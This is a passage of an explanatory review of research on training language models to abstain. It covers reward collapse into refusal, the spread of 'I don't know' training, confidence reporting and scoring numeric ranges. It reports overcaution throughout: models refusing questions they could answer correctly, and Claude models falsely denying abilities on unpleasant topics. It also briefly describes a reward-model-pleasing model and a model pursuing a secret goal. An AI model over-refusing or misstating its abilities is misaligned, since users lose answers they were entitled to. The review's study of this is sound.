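They tested these predictions by training only a small answer-or-abstain switch on top of a frozen language model. As predicted, the designed penalty made no difference below a certain answer rate. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered that threshold by a factor of 3.8, compared with a predicted factor of about four.

### Collapse in a language model

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on short questions from TriviaQA and a similar collection, PopQA. To meet the first condition, they chose four-fifths of the questions from those the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and one-fifth from those it got right at least 90% of the time. The answer threshold was 0.82. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read off the exact probability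 of answering. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the GRPO effect as the cause.

In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was below 0.00002 after 8,000 steps. The model could still answer these questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each one 256 times, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Nearly all of its refusals were therefore over-refusals by any reasonable scoring rule.

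A control experiment suggests that the hard questions caused the collapse. The researchers repeated the training with the same random choices and the same KL penalty, but ignored the rewards from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 at every check. At the end of training, the reward gradient was 108 in the control. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 10⁻⁹, consistent with the theory's prediction that both vanish.

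A developer training a model not to fabricate citations might combine many requests for references the model cannot supply with fewer population questions whose answers it can estimate well. This imbalance would resemble the one in the experiment. Nobody has tested such a mixture, and it would cause the same harm only if much the same process determines whether the model answers each kind of question.

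A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, although this model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to refuse. The median probability of answering was close to zero after ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. The matching control had reached 0.93 by step ten.

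The experiments show that the collapse can happen quickly in a real model. They provide less evidence about how often it happens in practice. Both models belong to one family, and the researchers chose the mix so that always answering would lose points. The models chose between answering and refusing with a single symbol at the start, before any reasoning. Che and colleagues did not test refusals that a model writes in its own words.

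*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closer to that case. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let the model work through each problem before writing either a number or "I don't know". Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its chance of success was so low that abstaining would have earned more reward on average. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. So a high penalty can suppress correct numeric answers even when the model doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining at the first symbol. But each of these problems has one exact solution that the model works out, unlike a question about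 an uncertain population.

### Where a similar reward worked

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on nearly the same reward without a collapse. It used GRPO with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and in the main results the model could consult retrieved documents. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieval.

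| Training | Right, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Abstaining scored like a wrong answer (−1) | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Abstaining scored −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| Abstaining scored 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Abstaining scored +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| TruthRL with a rule-based grader | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and raised the share of right ones. Compared with a model trained to treat abstaining as an error, its share of right answers was less than 4 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time.

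Without retrieval, the models lost somewhat more right answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and its wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%. In most of the fine-tuning experiments, right answers fell much more, while wrong answers fell by a similar amount or less.

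In the last row of the table, the reward was the same, but a simple rule-based grader replaced the language model that normally judged the answers during training. The trained model collapsed, abstaining on 96.4% of questions and getting essentially none right. Wei and colleagues explain that the language model gives a finer signal, which takes account of partly correct answers.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and TruthRL's success. When λ = 1, replacing the penalty with 1, as GRPO does, changes nothing. Training data that come with retrieved documents may also fail to meet the first condition, because the model is right often enough to gain points by answering. The table narrowly supports this, since Llama's responses before training were 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. The rule-based grader may have made answering lose points by rejecting right answers in unexpected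 wording. A grader that demands exact figures would also reject good estimates, and could cause a collapse even in a model whose estimates are mostly close.

The explanation is less convincing for the results without retrieval. In that setting, the untrained models gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, 44.5% against 40.1% for Llama and 48.1% against 30.6% for Qwen. After TruthRL training, 38.7% of Llama's answers and 24.9% of Qwen's were still right. If Wei and colleagues also trained these models without retrieval, the first condition probably held, yet the models did not collapse. Perhaps a model that reasons before it abstains can tell hard questions from easy ones better than one that decides whether to abstain at its first symbol.

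Other work on the same reward is divided. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best in nearly every comparison. Once all responses abstain, the model stops learning. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Che and colleagues count as another success, varies the points for abstaining with the model's accuracy on the question. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt to answer fails, 0 if half succeed, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if all succeed.

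Wei and colleagues also tested how far refusals spread to mathematics, which was not in their training data. The original model solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems and abstained on 0.7%. After TruthRL it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. After supervised fine-tuning on CRAG with "I don't know" as the answer to unknown questions, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%, even though a question counted as unknown only if all of 256 sampled responses were wrong.

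In that case, refusals spread from factual questions to ones with numeric answers, but not all of them were over-refusals. Fine-tuning on CRAG with ordinary answers alone reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%, perhaps because the model learned to answer without working through the problem. The model trained to refuse may have lost the same ability and been right to abstain on many of the problems.

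### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. In use, the application shows the answer only if c exceeds the answer threshold. The developer can change the threshold later without retraining the model.

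If an answer is right with probability q, the average reward changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. If the model reports 0 for an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average reward rises at a rate of 1.4 as c increases. This rate does not fade as c approaches 0, so a low report does not trap the model the way abstaining can.

The separate reward for correctness, α·Y, keeps the model from raising its score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Without it, a model that accurately reports its probability q of being right gets an average reward of 1 − q(1 − q). That is 0.79 for an answer that is right 30% of the time and 1 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. With any α above 1, an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

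Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with α = 2 and the same mix of questions as before, and applied the threshold of 0.82 to its reports. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

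The smaller model's coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the questions were ones the model got right more than 90% of the time. About a fifth of them still fell below the threshold after training. The researchers blame their method of estimating confidence, a simple linear calculation on the model's internal state. They did not test confidence stated in words, and they cite evidence that it reflects how firmly a model has committed to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

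Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained stated confidence with almost the same reward. Their method, RLCR, makes the model reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. RLCR uses α = 1 and no KL penalty. They prove that the model earns the highest reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

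The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to be unsure. Their model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. Training on mathematics lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

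According to Che and colleagues, α = 1 has one weakness, which is that a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence gets no training signal to improve. The RLCR models were far from that point, and their accuracy suggests that equal weights did no harm in these experiments.

Calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets outside training, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, about half the original model's 0.40 but still large enough to make a confidence threshold unreliable. For example, an answer with a 65% chance of being right could have a stated confidence of 86% and pass a threshold of 82%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to the same question, the stated confidences tended to add up to more than 1. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and adds a confidence drawn from the model's reasoning.

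A confidence report also needs something outside the model to turn it into a decision. Wei and colleagues object that a well-calibrated model that always answers still gives false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. That objection is fair if the user sees every answer, but not if the application filters answers by confidence. Testers can compare this filtering with trained abstention at equal coverage. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains the model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, with no outside rule. It notes that an earlier attempt at this failed to produce different behaviour for different targets.

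A model that reports its confidence in an uncertain number still gives an estimate. If it answers "about 450,000" with a confidence of 0.6, the application can withhold the figure or show it with the confidence beside it. But the report is only useful if the training grader accepts close answers. If the grader requires an exact match, an honest confidence in "about 450,000" would be near zero, and a confidence threshold would hide the estimate just as a refusal does. Che and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for being close.

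## Why a lesson about citations can reach numbers

No known study has trained a model only against fabricated citations and then tested it on numeric questions, so nobody knows whether such training makes models stop giving estimates, or how often.

None of the closest studies trains a model against fabricated citations and then tests it on uncertain numeric questions. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of open models at different stages of training. The study counts invented references but trains no model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does train on citations, but it teaches the model to make errors. In one example, the prompt gives a work from 2001 and its only author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the target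 response adds Stuart Russell as a co-author. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on "I don't know", refusals did spread to school mathematics, but the training used general factual questions, and the mathematics problems had exact solutions.

The rest of the case is indirect. It begins with what the training examples leave open.

### A toy rule with three features

Suppose a simple rule decides whether to refuse a question from three features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

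- *d*: the question calls for exact digits
- *u*: the model is unsure of the answer
- *s*: the user asks for a source

The rule computes

score = w_d·d + w_u·u + w_s·s + b

and refuses if the score is above zero. The developer's refused examples are all requests for references that the model cannot supply. Each has all three features, because a full reference includes a year, a volume and page numbers. The answered examples, such as "What is the capital of France?", have none of them.

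Many rules sort these examples perfectly. With weights of 0, 0 and 2 for *d*, *u* and *s*, and b = −1, the model refuses every request for a source and nothing else. With weights of 0, 2 and 0, it refuses whenever it is unsure. Nothing in the examples distinguishes these rules, because the three features always occur together.

A common way to break the tie is the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It has the smallest w_d² + w_u² + w_s² of any rule that gives every refused example a score of at least 1 and every answered example a score of at most −1. An answered example scores b, so b can be at most −1. A refused example scores the sum of the weights plus b, so the weights must add up to at least 2. The sum of squares is smallest when the three weights are equal, so each is 2/3 and b = −1.

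Under this rule, the model refuses any question with at least two of the three features. The question about Lyon's population in 1901 has two, because it calls for digits and the model is uncertain of them. Its score is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = +1/3, so the model refuses it, although no training example was a request for a number on its own. The model also refuses requests for references it can recall reliably, since these call for both digits and a source.

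Adding contrast examples, which have the same form as the refused ones but should be answered, changes the rule. The table shows the maximum-margin rule for each set of added examples and the scores it gives to an uncertain number and a known citation.

| Answered examples added | Weights for *d*, *u*, *s* | b | Unsure number | Known citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | −1 | +1/3, refuses | +1/3, refuses |
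| A known citation | 0, 2, 0 | −1 | +1, refuses | −1, answers |
| An unsure number | 0, 0, 2 | −1 | −1, answers | +1, refuses |
| Both | 0, 2, 2 | −3 | −1, answers | −1, answers |

The last row follows from comparing pairs of examples. An unsure number differs from an unsure citation only in lacking *s*, and their scores must be at least 2 apart, so w_s must be at least 2. A known citation differs from an unsure one only in lacking *u*, so w_u must also be at least 2. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are 0, 2 and 2, and b must then be −3.

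Adding only known citations makes the problem with numbers worse. A developer might well do this after noticing that the model withholds references it knows. Uncertainty then becomes the only feature that separates every refused example from every answered one, and the score of the Lyon question rises from 1/3 to 1.

Even the rule in the last row is crude. A half-remembered phone number has the same features as a half-remembered population, so a model following the rule gives both, although only the population is useful as an estimate.

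The toy example shows that the training data fit more than one lesson. It is not evidence about real models, which have far more than three features and may not weight them equally. The outcome also depends on how strongly each feature registers. If a request for a source counts as 2 instead of 1, the maximum-margin weights without any contrast examples become 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The Lyon question then scores −1/3 and is answered. If uncertainty counts as 2 instead, the question scores +2/3 and is refused. So it matters which of these features registers most strongly in a real model.

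Contrast examples also work only if the model can tell them from the examples it is trained to refuse. If it represents a number it is unsure of in almost the same way as a citation it is unsure of, the opposite labels produce the static conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe.

### How models react to a request for sources

Naboulsi's experiments suggest that a request for sources is a strong cue for models. One experiment kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt. Adding a request for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in post-trained checkpoints and lowered it in the three original base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. With three more checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, although one added base model also fabricated more when asked for citations.

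A request for citations can also lead to a longer answer, which leaves more room for errors. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. The request for citations still had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered analysis.

In terms of the toy rule, *s* is a strong feature in these models, which makes a narrow lesson about references more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment measured what the models wrote when asked for sources, and training to refuse might rely on other features.

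In the same study, the checkpoints almost never abstained, even with a prompt that explicitly permitted it, which suggests they had learned little about abstaining. For models like these, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, a developer's examples of declined citations might be among the first clear lessons in when to decline for lack of knowledge. If so, other examples would do little to limit how broadly the model applied the lesson.

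### Declining by default

A model's internal signals may also favour a broad lesson. Researchers can identify patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept, such as a famous person or being unable to answer. These patterns are called features, in a different sense from the toy's. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic found that "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a default refusal.

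Features that mark the conversation as one with an assistant activate "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. If the question names something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features inhibit the "can't answer" features and the model answers. Anthropic's researchers tested this by changing the features directly. They could make the model behave as though it had information it lacked, or the reverse.

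In one of their cases, the model was asked for a paper by a particular researcher and invented an answer. It could not name a paper by that researcher, but the name was familiar, and that was apparently enough to switch off the default. The features reflected whether the model had seen the name before, while the question required knowing a specific paper.

Training could correct this error in at least two ways. It could make the suppression depend on whether the model remembers a paper, which would leave other questions alone. Or it could strengthen the default, so that a familiar name is no longer enough to suppress it. That would also affect the question about Lyon, which the model answers partly because the name is familiar. Nobody has traced which of these changes results from training against fabricated citations.

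Even before such training, the mechanism is also poorly suited to numeric estimates, because a model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to how closely it can estimate a quantity. If a small town rarely appeared in its training data, the model might decline by default to estimate the population, even though it could use the town's region and status to place the figure between 2,000 and 20,000.

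It is unclear how general the mechanism is. Anthropic's account describes one model, and its researchers chose examples in which their tracing method worked. They acknowledge that it often fails. Some support comes from the forum post, which says that other researchers found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and changed its behaviour by intervening on them, though only in English. The post extends this work to Arabic, in which the model sometimes gets facts wrong and confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The mechanism still operated on that false belief, so it does not reliably separate what the model knows from what is merely familiar to it.

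Training may also make a model abstain more without changing what it knows. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reports that the model has a clear internal signal for whether a question has an answer, but that this signal is separate from its tendency to abstain. This fits Che and colleagues' collapsed model, which could still answer the easy questions it refused. However, the signal in Llama concerns whether a question has an answer at all, and the population of Lyon in 1901 has one. A model that is unsure of a number needs a different signal, for how far off its estimate is likely to be.

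### What different refusals have in common

If all refusals ran through the same internal process, training one kind could easily increase another. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much internal processing abstentions for lack of knowledge share with refusals of harmful or private requests.

Their data consist of 213 groups of four closely matched questions. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. The model should abstain if the target is fictional and refuse if it is a real person whose number is private. Each of these two questions has a control that the model should answer, worded as similarly as possible. The researchers kept only groups in which all six of their test models responded as intended to all four questions.

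For each kind of refusal, they took the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and subtracted the state for the matched control. Averaged over all the groups, this gives a direction in the model's internal space for that kind of refusal,

d = average of [h(refused question) − h(matched control)],

where h is the internal state at a given layer. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. The angle between them was therefore about 37 to 46 degrees.

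The researchers also report that a common component accounts for most of each direction, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because the cosine determines that length. If two directions of length 1 have cosine c, the part of each along the line midway between them has length √((1 + c)/2).

In a separate test of the overlap, Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell refused questions from their controls, using the model's internal state. A classifier trained on safety refusals was right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right at least 94% of the time on knowledge refusals, but only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%.

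The common direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and words such as "yes" and "sure" less likely. The two kinds of refusal may therefore share mostly the process of declining rather than the conditions that trigger it. Questions about citations and populations could share that process too, even if a model applies different tests to each before declining. The weak transfer from knowledge refusals shows that what a classifier learns can be quite specific to one kind of refusal.

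Still, an uncertain citation and an uncertain number probably have more in common than a fictional person and a private phone number, since a model that abstains on either does so because it doesn't know the answer. Son and colleagues did not compare different kinds of ignorance. Their knowledge questions mostly concern things that do not exist or that nothing supports, and their filtering removed any question on which the models disagreed. A number that a model can estimate to within 10% differs from these, and models would probably disagree about whether to answer it.

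Adding either refusal direction to a model's internal state generally made it refuse control questions that it had previously answered. The effect was large in one version of Llama and small in one of Gemma. The order of training also mattered. The researchers used CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' filtered recipe, to teach models to abstain, and a separate dataset to teach safety refusals. Models that learned to abstain before safety refusals kept most of their ability to answer. Models trained in the reverse order lost a substantial part of their general ability and answered fewer knowledge questions correctly. So the two kinds of training interact even though their questions differ, which the classifiers alone could not show.

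### Training that spread beyond its examples

Models can learn both a narrow and a broad lesson from the same training. Anthropic's researchers examined a model trained to please graders with known biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it replied "Chocolate". They traced this answer to a direct link from anything about recipes to chocolate, and to features for the graders' biases in general. The general features were active in every conversation with the assistant and contributed less to the answer than the direct link did. Suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The model also catered to biases that its training had never directly rewarded.

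A model trained against fabricated citations might learn not to invent references and, more weakly, not to state details it is unsure of. That weaker lesson could still make it refuse questions it was already close to declining.

A 2026 post by Chaurasia, Tan and Li on self-report fine-tuning gives an example of useful and harmful lessons spreading together. In this training, a model answers factual questions, falsely half the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on fewer than a thousand such dialogues. They then had it act as a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address, and asked whether it had been pursuing one. It admitted the goal almost every time, although its training had covered only exam questions.

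It also became much less accurate. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the fine-tuned model was wrong 48% of the time. A version trained on the original recipe for this method was wrong 43% of the time. The post gives the original GPT-4.1's error rate as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another. The lower figure may reflect how the researchers chose the questions, and the higher one may reflect what happened when they asked the model again. By either figure, the fine-tuned model's error rate was about 40 points higher or more. The model learned to tell falsehoods as well as admit them because the training dialogues contained both.

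The source of the false answers made a large difference. When Chaurasia and colleagues used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave, instead of answers it never gave, the model's error rate was only 11%. But its honesty also generalized much less. When told to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, it was no better than the untrained model at admitting the mistake.

They could not explain the difference. One idea was that the model believed its own mistakes and so did not learn to confess them. They tested this with two sets of wrong answers, one that the model gave 13% of the time on average and one that it gave 65% of the time. The lesson spread about equally poorly from both. These results come from one model and mostly from a single training run per condition, but they suggest that a developer cannot use the subject of the examples alone to predict how far a lesson will spread.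 By analogy, references that the model invented itself might teach a narrower lesson than invented references from elsewhere, but this is a guess, because the lesson here was to confess, not to abstain.

### An abstention rule in the wrong place

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) shows unwanted abstentions more directly. The researchers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small network that alters the model's internal state as it reads a question. The network learned to choose between two answers, or to respond "cannot answer" if the accompanying text lacked the information needed. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on others.

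After training on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the system with a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrongly abstained on 91% of the answerable questions in αNLI, which asks for the more plausible of two explanations. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues, it wrongly abstained on 70%.

These percentages cover all questions that have an answer, including ones the model would have got wrong. Without the added network, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the right explanation on αNLI 51% of the time, which is about chance, so many of those abstentions did little harm. On HellaSwag the unmodified model was right about 74% of the time, so the 70% figure is better evidence of over-refusal.

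The same kind of network also failed in the opposite direction. When trained on αNLI and tested on HellaSwag, it abstained on only 8% of the questions that lacked the necessary information. Training to abstain had set a boundary between answering and abstaining that suited one dataset but was wrong for others, where the network abstained or guessed too often, rather than simply making it cautious.

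Luo and colleagues write that both failures vanish with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, but in their later figures the failures are only much less frequent. After training on MuSiQue, this model still wrongly abstained on 26% of answerable questions in αNLI and 27% in HellaSwag. When they trained it on the same number of examples, split evenly between MuSiQue and αNLI, the rates fell to 5% and 10%. The αNLI rate no longer tests how training carries over to other datasets, since αNLI was now in the training data. But the HellaSwag rate also fell by more than half, without any HellaSwag examples in training.

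Most of the remaining problem came from the cut-off. The larger system's internal probability of "cannot answer" still ranked questions well, and was higher for the unanswerable question than for the answerable one in 92% to 97% of pairs, depending on the data. Moving the cut-off to fit the new dataset raised overall accuracy by 6 to 8 points. If training on citations has the same effect on numeric questions, a model may still be able to tell its good estimates from its poor ones while refusing too many of both.

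Reading the model's existing signals worked better than training a new judgment. The researchers computed the average difference in the model's internal state between questions with and without enough information, and used that direction to decide when to abstain. With the 7-billion-parameter model, applying this direction to a new dataset reduced the share of correct decisions by 2.3 points on average. The drop was 16.4 points for a trained network of the kind described above and 22.2 points for a small fine-tuned addition to the weights. On new data, both trained versions did worse than asking the model whether it had enough information.

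In these experiments the model judges whether a passage contains an answer, while a model asked about Lyon has to judge whether its own memory is reliable. The comparison is still useful because it separates two effects of training on abstention. The training can change which questions the model treats as uncertain, and it can change how uncertain the model must be before it declines to answer.

### When refusal did not spread

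Refusal can also stay tied to its training conditions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, meaning it no longer declined any of them.

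That failure to generalise is striking because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. The training method may explain it. For short questions, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. They used a form of GRPO, which can reinforce a refusal only if the model produces one. Without the instruction, the model may have refused too rarely at the start for training to reinforce refusals. In the toy rule, the instruction would be a fourth feature with almost all the weight.

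In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also report that a refusal habit did spread from short questions, where models had learned caution, to requests for longer answers. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, one trained model declined about 30% of the requests and another about 20%.

The training data make this less clear. They also included requests for longer answers, which earned the full factual reward only if every claim was correct. A refusal makes no factual claims, so it may have met that condition automatically. The penalty for giving too little information was at most 0.2 points, which would leave a refusal with about 0.8. The models could therefore have learned directly from this reward to refuse requests for long answers. If the test prompts for biographies also contained the instruction, the result would be consistent with the experiment in which refusals disappeared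 without the instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning may depend less on an instruction. The developer writes the refusal into every relevant example, so the model can learn from refusals without first producing one by chance. Wei and colleagues found that refusals spread to mathematics far more after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation.

A developer might try to use this dependence to protect numeric estimates by adding an instruction such as "give only references that you are sure exist" to every training example about citations. The model might then refuse only when the instruction is present, and would still estimate populations. But most users will not include such an instruction when they ask for a source, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment the refusals disappeared without it, so the model could go back to inventing references for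 these users.

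## What an honest answer to an uncertain numeric question contains

Developers who want to stop invented references without losing estimates must decide how a model should answer when it can only estimate a number. Suppose a model can't reproduce the figure from the 1901 census of Lyon, but can infer from other information about the city that there is a 90% chance the population was between 400,000 and 520,000. It could answer in at least five ways.

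| Answer | What it asserts | When it is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "452,317" | The model knows the count to the last digit | Only if it remembers the count |
| "About 450,000" | The true figure is near 450,000 | If the truth is probably as near as the rounding suggests |
| "Between 400,000 and 520,000, and I am 90% sure" | There is one chance in ten that the truth lies outside | If nine in ten such ranges contain the truth |
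| "In the hundreds of thousands" | The truth lies between 100,000 and a million | Here, almost certainly, though the model could say much more |
| "I cannot estimate this" | The model has nothing on which to base an estimate | Not in this case |

The rounded figure is ambiguous because it doesn't show how coarsely the model rounded. A reader could take it to mean 445,000 to 455,000 if they think the model rounded to the nearest 10,000, or 425,000 to 475,000 if they think it rounded to the nearest 50,000. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on 460,000, the truth has about a 10% chance of falling in the narrower range and a 49% chance of falling in the wider one. Saying "About 450,000, but I could be off by 60,000" removes the ambiguity.

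### When a refusal is false

A model that says "I cannot estimate this" when it can make an estimate is making a false claim about itself. The refusal seems safe because it contains no figure that could be wrong.

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a post about older Claude models, gives examples of such claims. Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat or a mango using text characters, but when asked about a bomb or death, it said it couldn't draw with text characters at all. The skill is the same in each case, so the denials were false. About three-quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects produced this split, and none produced the reverse.

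A second example is less clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access, was asked to search GitHub for projects about "delicious fish" and listed some. When asked the same about "rotten fish", it replied that it could not search GitHub. That was literally true, but Anthropic objects that the model read "search" narrowly, which let it do less. The refusal may still have been the better answer, since the projects it listed about "delicious fish" may not exist.

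The Lyon question allows both kinds of refusal. "I have no reliable figure for 1901" is true if the user wants the exact count, though many users would accept an estimate. "I cannot estimate it" is false whichever the user wants. Testers can check a claim of inability by making the model answer. When Che and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to refuse everything, it answered nearly all the easy questions correctly.

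A false refusal always misinforms the user, but whether it is also dishonest depends on its cause. A model fine-tuned on thousands of "I don't know" responses may repeat the phrase without checking whether it has an estimate, which is closer to a bad habit than to a lie. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often its models deny their abilities, or why.

### When no figure is the better answer

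The main argument for withholding an estimate is that people copy numbers without their caveats. Someone may put "450,000" in a caption and leave out "though I am not certain", and the next reader will take it for a census figure. A range is harder to separate from its uncertainty, although a careless user can still copy only the midpoint.

Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that the "probably" in "Probably March 10, 1879" also doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Their example is Einstein's birthday, which was March 14. The answer "1879" would have been correct, and anyone could copy it without a caveat.

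Sometimes a wrong number also does far more harm than a right one does good. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, an estimate 30% too high could be dangerous, and the package leaflet has the right dose. Someone who is told they have "about a month" to appeal a court ruling may miss a 28-day deadline and lose the case. In both cases the penalty for a wrong answer is high and the acceptable error is small, so the model may never reach the answer threshold.

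A model can honestly refuse an uncertain numeric question by giving the real reason. For example, "I won't give a dose from memory, because a small error could harm your child" is true even if the model could have come close, whereas "I know nothing about doses of this medicine" might be false.

A question about Lyon's population in 1901 carries no such risk. A refusal protects only the user who needs the exact count, and the model can protect that user just as well by giving a range and saying that the census has the exact figure.

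### Scoring a range

A useful range is narrow and contains the truth. The interval score, which Robert Winkler published in 1972, combines the two. For a range from L to U,

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × miss,

where the miss is the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. α is the share of ranges that are allowed to miss, so a 90% range has α = 0.1 and each unit of miss costs 20. Lower scores are better.

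The table shows scores for several answers, in thousands, measured against the museum's figure of 460,000 with α = 0.1. An exact figure counts as a range of zero width. The refusal counts as a range of 100,000 to a million, assuming the user already knew that the population was in that range and learned nothing more.

| Answer | Range | Width | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "About 450,000", to the nearest 10,000 | 445–455 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
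| "Between 400,000 and 520,000" | 400–520 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| "452,317" | 452.3 | 0 | 154 | 154 |
| "Between 430,000 and 440,000" | 430–440 | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| "In the hundreds of thousands" | 100–1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| "I cannot estimate this" | 100–1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The order of magnitude scores no better than the refusal because this user already knew it. It would help someone who didn't know whether Lyon was a town or a large city.

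On a single question, an exact figure can score well by luck, as "452,317" does here. Over many questions with the same bell curve of uncertainty, an exact figure at the centre of the curve would score about 580 on average and the 90% range about 150. Even the exact figure would beat the refusal's 900, although it implies far more precision than the model has.

The score is lowest on average when the model states its true uncertainty, without exaggerating its confidence or hedging. Raising the upper end of a range by one unit adds 1 to the width and, if the truth lies above the range, lowers the penalty by 2/α. These effects balance on average when the truth has an α/2 chance of lying above the range, and the same holds for the lower end. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the best range leaves a 5% chance of the truth lying on each side.

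A narrow range can be worse than a refusal. The range of 430,000 to 440,000 scores below 900 only if it misses by less than 44,500. If the model claims 99% confidence in the range, α is 0.01, each unit of miss adds 200 to the score, and the same answer scores 4,010. So the advice to give a range instead of refusing is good only if models make their ranges wide enough.

### How often models' ranges contain the truth

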